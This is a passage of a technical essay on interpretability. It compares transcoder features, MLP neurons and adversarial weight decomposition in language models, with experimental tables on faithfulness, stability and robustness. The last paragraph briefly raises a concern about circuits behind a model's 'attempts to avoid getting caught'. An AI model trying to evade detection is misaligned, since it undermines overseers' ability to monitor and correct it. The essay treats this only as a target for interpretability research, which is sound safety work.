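No sparse transcoder could reach an alignment of 1, because its few active features limit the rank of its Jacobian, but this limit explains only part of the shortfall. The researchers also measured the alignment using only the MLP's most active neurons, keeping as many as the transcoder had active features. In the late layers of the six Gemma transcoders they tested, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder, closing most of the gap to the best score possible at that rank.

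A simple case suggests that the measure doesn't favour copies of single neurons by design. Suppose a concept switches on ten neurons, each with a slope of 1, whose input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are their output directions. A faithful feature for the concept would read the sum of the ten input directions and write the sum of the ten output directions, both scaled to length 1. Its cosine similarity with each neuron is only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ for both the input and output directions, far too low to count as a neuron feature. But it captures a tenth of each of the ten neurons' contributions to the Jacobian, so it adds as much to the match as an exact copy of one neuron would. The low score of the other features is therefore decent evidence that most of them aren't faithful summaries of larger groups of neurons.

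The researchers ran this test only on JumpReLU transcoders, and a Jacobian covers only very small changes to the input. They did not systematically test whether the pattern holds for faithfulness under larger interventions, but one of their case studies gives some indication.

Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that the model relies on heavily for addition. Setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for the same layer, the new study selected 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Of these, 63 had decoders that closely matched one of the neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, so these features captured most of the mechanism.

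Removing the 24 less aligned features alone had no noticeable effect, so the researchers consider them artefacts of incomplete training. I think that reading is too simple, because removing only the 63 well-aligned features left accuracy at 75.2%, while removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6%. The 24 therefore seem to matter once the other 63 are gone.

### Training again from a different start

If a feature reflects something in the original layer, a second transcoder trained on that layer should learn it too. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder each had a similarity above 0.7 with its own. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

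| Transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 9,800 | 94% | 9% |
| TopK, 256,000 features | 20,400 | 89% | 3% |
| TopK, 1 million features | 22,000 | 91% | 1% |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 67,000 | nearly all | about 22% |

With TopK, making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of recurring features. The total of 22,000 is close to 20,480, the number of units in the layer when each neuron counts twice. The researchers see little reason to expect even larger transcoders to find many more stable features.

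The JumpReLU result is harder to reconcile with the paper's main claim. About 54,000 of the recurring JumpReLU features aren't neuron features, about four times the number that are. The researchers acknowledge this group but don't explain it. The seed experiments therefore don't fully support the abstract's statement that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

The two results are compatible if many JumpReLU features recur across training runs without matching the MLP's Jacobian. Two runs can learn the same wrong features because the loss favours those features in both. Olah's datapoint feature would presumably recur for this reason.

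The way TopK features train partly explains their instability. The researchers compared a transcoder's starting weights with its weights after 15,000 steps. The encoders of neuron features had moved so far that their median similarity to their starting directions was close to zero. For the other features it was 0.48, and many were above 0.8. Two random directions in this 2,560-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so many of these other features still pointed largely in their starting directions. Two runs with different starting points would therefore be unlikely to learn the same ones.

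Training doesn't always leave features that match no neuron near their starting points. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that still fired had moved far from theirs, whether or not they matched a neuron.

Initialization also affects the number of neuron features. When the researchers initialized each encoder at a neuron's input direction, with a little noise, 92% of features ended training with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after an ordinary random initialization. The transcoders also reached the same loss sooner. But a feature that starts at a neuron's direction and stays there is weaker evidence than one that reaches it from a random start, and the researchers accept that this means their definition of a neuron feature isn't robust.

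Bushnaq and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 between runs for per-layer transcoders trained on their own layer's output, which could reflect only slightly more agreement than the table shows. Their figure averages over each feature's closest match, whereas the table counts features that pass a threshold on both encoder and decoder. An average of 0.81 is possible with only 37% of matches above 0.7, if those are nearly perfect and the rest are just below 0.7. That 37% is not far from the 30% of features that recur in the smallest TopK dictionary, or the third of still-firing features that recur in the JumpReLU one.

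Gemma 3 4B is also about 60 times larger than Bushnaq and colleagues' network. Agreement falls sharply as TopK dictionaries grow, too, so neither figure measures how stable transcoders are in general.

### Matching outputs without recovering the parts

Transcoders don't recover all of the neurons, possibly because they have a different form from the gated layers they imitate. To test this, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained ordinary gated MLPs, with no sparsity penalty, to reproduce the output of layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. The largest of these MLPs was the same size as the original.

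| Neurons in the student | Original neurons matched |
|---|---|
| 10,240 (same as the original) | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% |

The largest student had an FVU of 0.023 but still failed to match more than a quarter of the original's neurons. The smallest had an FVU of 0.152, so it explained about 85% of the variance while matching almost none of them. Training a substitute on a layer's inputs and outputs rewards it for computing the same function, but even with an identical architecture, this didn't fully determine how the substitute computes it.

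The smaller students seem to have spread some of the missing neurons' work over other neurons. For example, no neuron in the 2,560-neuron student matched an original neuron that fires on an opening parenthesis, but neurons for dashes, commas and digits together pushed the output in roughly the right direction at the right times. Such a substitute could have low reconstruction error and still mislead anyone who interpreted its neurons one by one.

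SAEs trained on an MLP's output recover neurons too. The researchers trained two SAEs with 262,144 features each and looked for features whose encoder and decoder both matched the vector a neuron writes. With a looser threshold of 0.5, the matching features made up 4.4% of all features and 19.2% of activations. About 83% of the matching features also appeared in the other SAE, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

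So finding a layer's units doesn't require training on the layer's computation. Unlike an SAE trained on the layer's output, a transcoder receives the layer's input, so its encoder can also match the neuron's input direction.

### Neurons as a replacement model

If the most faithful features are copies of neurons, it is worth testing whether the neurons alone would be enough. Ameisen and colleagues found that thresholded neurons did worse than transcoders on both reconstruction and output match, and the new study reproduced this on Gemma 3 4B. Keeping only the most active neurons gave a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than predicting the average. This is probably partly because Gemma 3 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which distorts the result when most neurons are missing.

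The researchers then kept around 50 neurons per layer and passed their combined output through one trained linear map, $\hat y = W y$. This brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, although the FVU stayed higher than theirs. The result held across several models.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the transcoders, because the researchers trained the linear maps partly on the KL divergence itself but used the transcoders as released. Fine-tuning on the output had helped Lindsey and colleagues' skip transcoders, so similar training might have narrowed or closed this gap. Single linear maps have less room than whole transcoders to compensate for one another's errors across layers, but nobody has run the input-switching test on these models.

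Comparing the neuron-based models with each other is more convincing because they all had the same training. Adding a skip path and a separate correction for each neuron reduced the FVU but not the KL divergence. The researchers infer that transcoders reconstruct some structure that is irrelevant to the model's behaviour, as Braun and colleagues had found for SAEs. If this is right, squared error rewards transcoders for learning features that represent things the rest of the network doesn't use, even though transcoders are trained to reproduce the layer's computation.

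Arora and colleagues built a full circuit-tracing method on neurons. According to the new study, their neuron circuits are in some settings as sparse and faithful as circuits built from learned features. With 10 to 100 units per token, graphs built from Google DeepMind's transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons, but graphs built from the researchers' own TopK transcoders did not.

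Neuron graphs can still lead to useful interventions. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when a user sets it impossible puzzles and keeps rejecting its answers. The researchers traced this behaviour to a pool of neurons, and a language model picked out 41 that seemed related to emotion, such as ones that promote "sorry" or "guilt". Reversing these neurons' outputs and quadrupling their strength reduced the share of conversations with a high distress rating from 66% to 31%. Scores on two standard benchmarks didn't change. The edit works directly on the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on a transcoder's accuracy, although the explanation of what the neurons do could still be wrong.

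### What transcoders add

Transcoder features isolate specific word pairs, such as "social security", much better than neurons do. The researchers took 1,500 common pairs and, for each one, found the feature or neuron that best distinguished the pair from either word without the other. They then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. It did 75.6% of the time for a Gemma 3 4B transcoder and almost never for neurons.

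The neurons do contain the information. A classifier using eight neurons could pick out the pairs nearly as well as one using eight transcoder features. But no single neuron responded mainly to the pair, so a person reading the neurons one at a time would miss it. A good classification score is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents a concept. On a set of 113 broader yes-or-no tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoder features on all eight models tested.

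It is unclear whether the models themselves process these pairs as units. Training for sparsity can favor a dedicated feature for a frequent pair, as in Olah's repeated-input experiment. The figure also depends heavily on the training method. On Qwen 3 4B, it was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK one.

Transcoder features are also easier to interpret than neurons when weaker activations are included. The researchers gave a language model ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked which unit a further text activated. The model told neurons apart about as well as transcoder features when the texts came only from the strongest activations, but neurons became noticeably harder to tell apart when the texts came from the whole range. A feature that fires on only some of a neuron's texts may leave out the more confusing ones.

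The best example of a transcoder separating mixed neurons comes from a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, the word activates three neurons:

- one that responds to "red" but also to "transparent"
- one for colours in general
- one for similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy"

A TopK transcoder for this layer has two features that fire only on "red" and aren't copies of any of these neurons. Their decoders are close to weighted sums of a few neurons' output vectors. One feature's decoder has a similarity of 0.73 to the closest single neuron's output vector and 0.85 to a combination of four.

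This is what a transcoder should do if concepts are spread over several neurons. But Google DeepMind's transcoder for the same layer didn't separate the concepts. Its graph for this prompt contained only neuron features, one of which mixed "red" and "transparent" in the same way as the original neuron.

Some evidence suggests that small combinations of neurons are common. When a transcoder feature fires, the neuron closest to it is among the 128 most active about 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. The researchers also built a transcoder whose features could fire only when an assigned neuron was among the most active. This restriction raised the FVU by only 0.026. But they couldn't find a general way to describe the combinations, and a training loss designed to encourage such combinations didn't make them easier to understand.

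Many recent models use mixture-of-experts layers, which divide the MLP into many small ones and run only a few on each token. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B has 131,584 neurons, about half the number of features in a typical transcoder. A transcoder trained on this layer matched only 25.6% of the neurons. The researchers recommend against using transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron in the layer, which in practice means not using them for mixture-of-experts models.

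### The renewed case for neurons

These results make neurons more attractive only if people can understand the neurons. Shone and Dunlap argue that earlier work looked too much at what makes a neuron fire and too little at what it outputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about who wrote a Gospel. Its output is "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper), but an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

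They also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning if they move it to most other layers. Facts are spread over many neurons, and many of these usually have to change before the model gets a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that selected neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

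Cammarata offers a different explanation for neurons that look mixed, which the essay calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones too. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it had combined unrelated things. On this view, a transcoder that splits such a neuron into separate features would remove a connection the network had learned.

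The evidence shows a smaller change since 2023 than the headline figures suggest. Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, while the recent audit counted roughly 90% of poles. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that these figures aren't directly comparable because the model, the tools and the standard all changed. A fairer comparison uses the older model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in that model have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is still a large increase, which suggests that better tools account for much of the change.

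Using neurons removes one source of error, because a neuron is part of the original model and can't have a different mechanism from it. Researchers can still describe a neuron wrongly or leave out something important. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* covers only strong activations on single tokens, in base models and mostly in English, and uses automated measures without systematic human ratings.

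According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda worries that people may understand some of what each neuron does without ever getting a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different role when it fires with another neuron. The "red" prompt is a harmless example, because none of the three neurons represents "red" by itself and the answer depends on their combination.

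## Decomposing weights instead of activations

Neurons are part of the original network, but some are hard to understand individually. Parameter decomposition also works with parts of that network, splitting its weights into simple pieces that can each involve many neurons. The network needs only a few of these pieces on any input.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a transcoder can always learn a different mechanism from the layer it imitates, because it is a different kind of function. Its designers have to guess in advance what form the layer's computation takes, and if they guess wrong, the transcoder may match the outputs some other way. By contrast, any combination of pieces of the weights is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. The group also has a practical motive, since changing a model means editing its weights, and a transcoder doesn't show which ones to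 edit.

Decomposing the weights doesn't identify the mechanism by itself, though. A weight matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in infinitely many ways, just as 12 is both 5 + 7 and 4 + 8. Which decomposition you get depends on the other constraints the pieces have to satisfy.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Apollo Research (2025) reports that the method found the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one with features in superposition. But each component was as large as the whole network, and the method needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute needed by using much simpler components and removing them at random to see which ones mattered. Neither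 method had decomposed a whole language model.

### Pieces, importances and masks

Their successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one pieces and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$, much like a transcoder feature without a threshold. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ contains whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and $\Delta$ always sum to the original weights.

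A second network reads the model's activations and predicts how much each piece matters at each token. It gives the piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. If the importance is 1, the piece has to stay. If it is 0, removing some or all of the piece shouldn't affect the model's output. During training, each piece's strength is

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 0.3 can therefore have any strength from 0.3 to 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

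Training runs the model with these altered strengths and penalises any KL divergence from the original predictions. It also penalises importance, so the second network learns to minimise the number of pieces it marks as necessary.

For the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the second network has about 540 million parameters, judging by its dimensions. That is roughly 19 times as many as the weights it helps to decompose. It can also use information from later tokens, which the language model can't. A piece's read direction shows what the piece responds to, but unlike with a transcoder feature, the rule for when it matters is inside the second network, which nobody has interpreted.

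### The lookup table

A simpler test would remove all the unimportant pieces together and check that the output stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why this is too weak. They imagine a decomposition with one piece for each data point, which gives the right output by itself and is marked as important only on that data point. One more piece, never marked as important, makes all the pieces sum to the original weights. This decomposition reconstructs every output perfectly, but it is just a lookup table of the training data.

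For example, suppose a layer has a single weight of 3 and there are 1,000 data points. Each data point gets its own piece with a weight of 3, and the last piece has a weight of −2,997, so the pieces sum to 3. On any input $x$, the piece for that data point gives the correct output, $3x$. But if one other data point's piece stays on, the output is $6x$. The lookup table therefore fails if the unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination.

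This requirement can also rule out the shortcut that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) learn. In the earlier two-layer example, the first layer writes $u$, and the second reads $u$ and writes $v$. Suppose a decomposition has a first-layer piece P that writes both $u$ and $v$, and another, Q, that cancels the $v$. Together they equal the original first-layer weights. Piece R is the second layer's real step. If the decomposition marks P as important but not Q or R, these are the results when $u = 1$:

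| Pieces left on | Amount of $v$ (correct value: 1) |
|---|---|
| P | 1 |
| P and Q | 0 |
| P and R | 2 |
| P, Q and R | 1 |

The shortcut gives the right answer if Q and R are both on or both off, so it would pass the simpler test. It gives the wrong answer when only one of them is on.

Another benefit is that explanations of separate inputs can be combined. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second input, both sets together should still give the right output on both.

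Some wrong mechanisms still pass. The AND gate's input weights are (1, 1), which could be split into (2, 0) and (−1, 1). If the two inputs always occur together in the training text, the (−1, 1) piece contributes zero, so removing it changes nothing and the gate again seems to depend only on $x_1$. One advantage over a transcoder is that the decomposition still contains the (−1, 1) piece. On the input (1, 0), running both pieces gives the right answer, and removing (−1, 1) gives the wrong one.

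### Finding the worst removal

With thousands of pieces, there are too many combinations to test them all. Random removals catch many errors, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained only on them still had some combinations that made the reconstruction worse than random. They added an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of $r_c$ to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. It makes three adjustments per training step, and training then updates the pieces and importances to reduce the resulting error.

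An adversary with no restrictions would be too strict a test. In a network with superposition, circuits that aren't in use still add a little interference, most of which cancels out. If 100 unused circuits each add 0.1 or −0.1 at random, the total is typically about 1 in size. By removing the circuits that add −0.1, the adversary could raise the total to about 5. In evaluation, the adversary therefore has to use the same removals for every passage in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit the noise on a particular input.

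The full loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$ are the KL divergences under the two kinds of removal, and $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ keeps the remainder small. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}$ is the sum of $g^p$ over all pieces, averaged over tokens. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the important pieces.

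$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}$ discourages pieces that do several unrelated jobs. Two circuits can share one rank-one piece if, for example, they write in the same direction, and the importance penalty does not favor separating them. A piece that matters on $s$ tokens adds $s \log_2(1+s)$ to the frequency penalty, before averaging over the batch, so the penalty grows slightly faster than $s$. One piece that matters on 512 tokens adds about 4,609, while two pieces that matter on 256 tokens each add about 4,099 in total, so separating the circuits lowers the loss.

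### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and MLP weight matrices of the 67-million-parameter model they had used to test transcoders with switched inputs. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these had some importance at each token.

| Pieces used, without the remainder | Loss |
|---|---|
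| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Random partial removals | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 |

The pieces therefore add up to almost exactly the original model, but the 205 that matter on a typical token don't fully explain its predictions. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

Many of the pieces are easy to interpret. In one test, a language model had to pick out the one text on which a piece didn't matter from several on which it did. After the researchers excluded importances below 0.1, the pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoders' features.

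The method also works on attention, which transcoders don't address and attribution graphs usually hold fixed. An attention head computes how much to attend to each earlier token by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from the earlier one. The researchers found a piece of the query matrix and a piece of the key matrix that together direct attention to the previous few tokens. Both pieces span several heads and matter on more than 96% of tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

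Researchers can also edit a piece directly in the original model. The group changed the write direction of a piece involved in emoticons so that the model would follow a colon with "o". This worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples got the same result with fewer side effects. The group chose this example because the model seemed to have only a few pieces for emoticons, so this behavior may have been unusually easy to edit.

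### Comparing the pieces with transcoder features

At a given level of sparsity, the decomposition increased loss less than either per-layer transcoders or CLTs trained in the usual way. Sparsity is hard to compare across these methods because each piece of the decomposition belongs to one weight matrix, while an MLP has two matrices and a CLT feature writes to several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active units in three ways, including the total number of parameters in use, and got the same result each time.

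This comparison favours the decomposition because it trains on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders train on each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. On clean inputs, per-layer transcoders with 16 active features added about 0.23 to the loss, while the decomposition added about 0.42. The researchers consider the decomposition's higher loss an expected result of its faithfulness, because a transcoder can lower its loss by compensating for other layers' errors.

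The input-switching test somewhat supports this. Unlike those transcoders, the decomposition was stable, adding between 0.32 and 0.42 whether its inputs were clean or carried errors from earlier layers. This stability is plausible because training had already exposed the pieces to many partial removals, and because they use the original layer's nonlinearity.

The added loss was also in this range when the researchers replaced only one MLP at a time. This is harder to explain, because replacing one MLP should do less damage than replacing all four. It is also unclear why the added loss is higher than the 0.23 from keeping only the important pieces in all 24 matrices. Stability is a good sign, but these results need more explanation before they count as strong evidence.

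Weight decomposition differs most clearly from transcoders in feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Four decompositions each used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, although the largest had room for eight times as many as the smallest. Making transcoder dictionaries eight times larger increased the number of features in use almost proportionally.

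They also measured what share of units in a small decomposition or dictionary had more than one close match in a large one, based on their write directions. The share was 2.7% for the weight pieces and 57.0% for per-layer transcoders. This is weaker evidence that splitting is rare than the stable number of pieces in use. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, but even two decompositions of the same size had an average best match of only 0.48, so many pieces may have had no match at all.

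A participant in an online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argued that a network can use superposition to represent more variables than it has dimensions, but can't contain more circuits than it has weights. This limit is very high for a large model, so it doesn't explain why the number settled near 7,000 here.

### Robustness and repeated runs

The decomposition's main weakness is that an adversary that searches long enough can still find removals that harm the model's output. The following table shows the KL divergence from the original model after a given number of search steps. The adversary can freely remove the remainder and any piece with an importance of 0, but not pieces with an importance of 1.

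| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If a model gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, its divergence from the original would be at most about 10.8. After 160 steps, removing supposedly unimportant pieces therefore makes the predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want perfect robustness, because the adversary can exploit harmless interference, but they say they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals that researchers are likely to make in practice. That standard is reasonable for editing a model. However, interference on single inputs probably can't explain the whole failure, because the adversary had to use the same removals across a batch of 128 passages. The researchers think much better robustness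 is possible.

Separate training runs also produce different pieces. When the researchers compared runs as they had for transcoders, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for read directions, 0.48 for write directions and 0.28 for whole pieces. These values are well above those for untrained pieces (0.13, 0.13 and 0.01) but below the 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. The differences may not matter for predicting the model's behaviour if many decompositions are equally faithful, but they weaken any claim that one set of pieces is the network's real set of mechanisms.

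Keeping the original neurons also means tracing effects through thousands of them again, which transcoders were designed to avoid. In preliminary measurements, the pieces seem to interact at the neurons in simpler ways than the worst case, but the group doesn't consider these measurements definitive. Its circuit diagrams are still attribution graphs.

### Larger models

In a May 2026 post, Bushnaq and colleagues called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Later work gives mixed support for this claim. In a September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues describe the approach's scalability and interpretation as still under evaluation.

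Decomposing only the weights needed for a particular task takes less computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) did this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, putting everything else into the remainder. On the same four-layer model, they extracted 1,638 pieces for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, using about 7% of the computation the full decomposition needed. A model made only of these pieces had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested.

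They then tried the method on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. They targeted just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". They found 248 pieces and picked two pairs that seemed specific to these prompts, then swapped the write directions within each pair and rescaled them. The edited model completed each prompt with the other's abbreviation, and its predictions on most other text barely changed.

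This is good evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, because the researchers changed the original weights and training hadn't optimised for such a swap. They tried the swap only on these two pairs, so they didn't pick the success from many attempts. But they acknowledge that short memorised phrases are easy targets. They also warn that if a model has redundant ways to do something, the method may find only some of them and leave the rest in the remainder. As of July 2026, the four-layer model was still the largest anyone had fully decomposed.

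Results from outside the original group are less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested adversarial parameter decomposition on one weight matrix from each of three models and compared it with transcoders trained to imitate the same matrix and with their own method. The scores below show how often a language model correctly identified the odd text out, where guessing would give 0.20.

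| Matrix | Adversarial decomposition | Transcoder | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention output | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Cao and colleagues also removed the pieces that most affected a chosen SAE feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to others. Removing these pieces was no more precise than removing random ones for adversarial decomposition, but 2.5 to 4.3 times as precise for transcoders.

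They were testing a rival to their own method, and they used the same loss coefficients for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say the importance coefficient usually needs retuning for each new model. However, automatically adjusting the sparsity penalty didn't change the result. Even if better tuning would help, the amount required is a serious obstacle for large models.

Cao and colleagues' own method combines the SAE and transcoder objectives. One set of sparse features has to reconstruct the model's activations, as in an SAE, and also determine which weight pieces are active. The active pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output from its input, as in a transcoder. Cao and colleagues argue that the activations help to choose among the many possible ways to split the weights.

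They also point out that a transcoder trained on a single matrix can be seen as a weight decomposition, in which the encoder gives each piece's read direction and the decoder its write direction. Neither such a transcoder nor their own method has to add up to the original weights or withstand the removal of pieces in any combination. Adding these requirements to transcoders generally lowered their scores, but the scores measured how interpretable and editable the pieces were, so they aren't evidence about whether the requirements make a decomposition more faithful.

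Transcoder researchers don't seem to have published a direct reply to Bushnaq and colleagues' argument. Olah has raised the same concern about transcoders learning different mechanisms, and he corresponded with the group about how pieces interact in neurons. Ameisen also discussed the technical details with them.

One commenter on the May post worried that the method depends on each piece mattering on only a few tokens, and that the circuits most important for safety, such as those behind a model's attempts to avoid getting caught, might be active much more often. One person replied that the method had found the previous-token pieces even though they matter on nearly every token. That person conceded that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.
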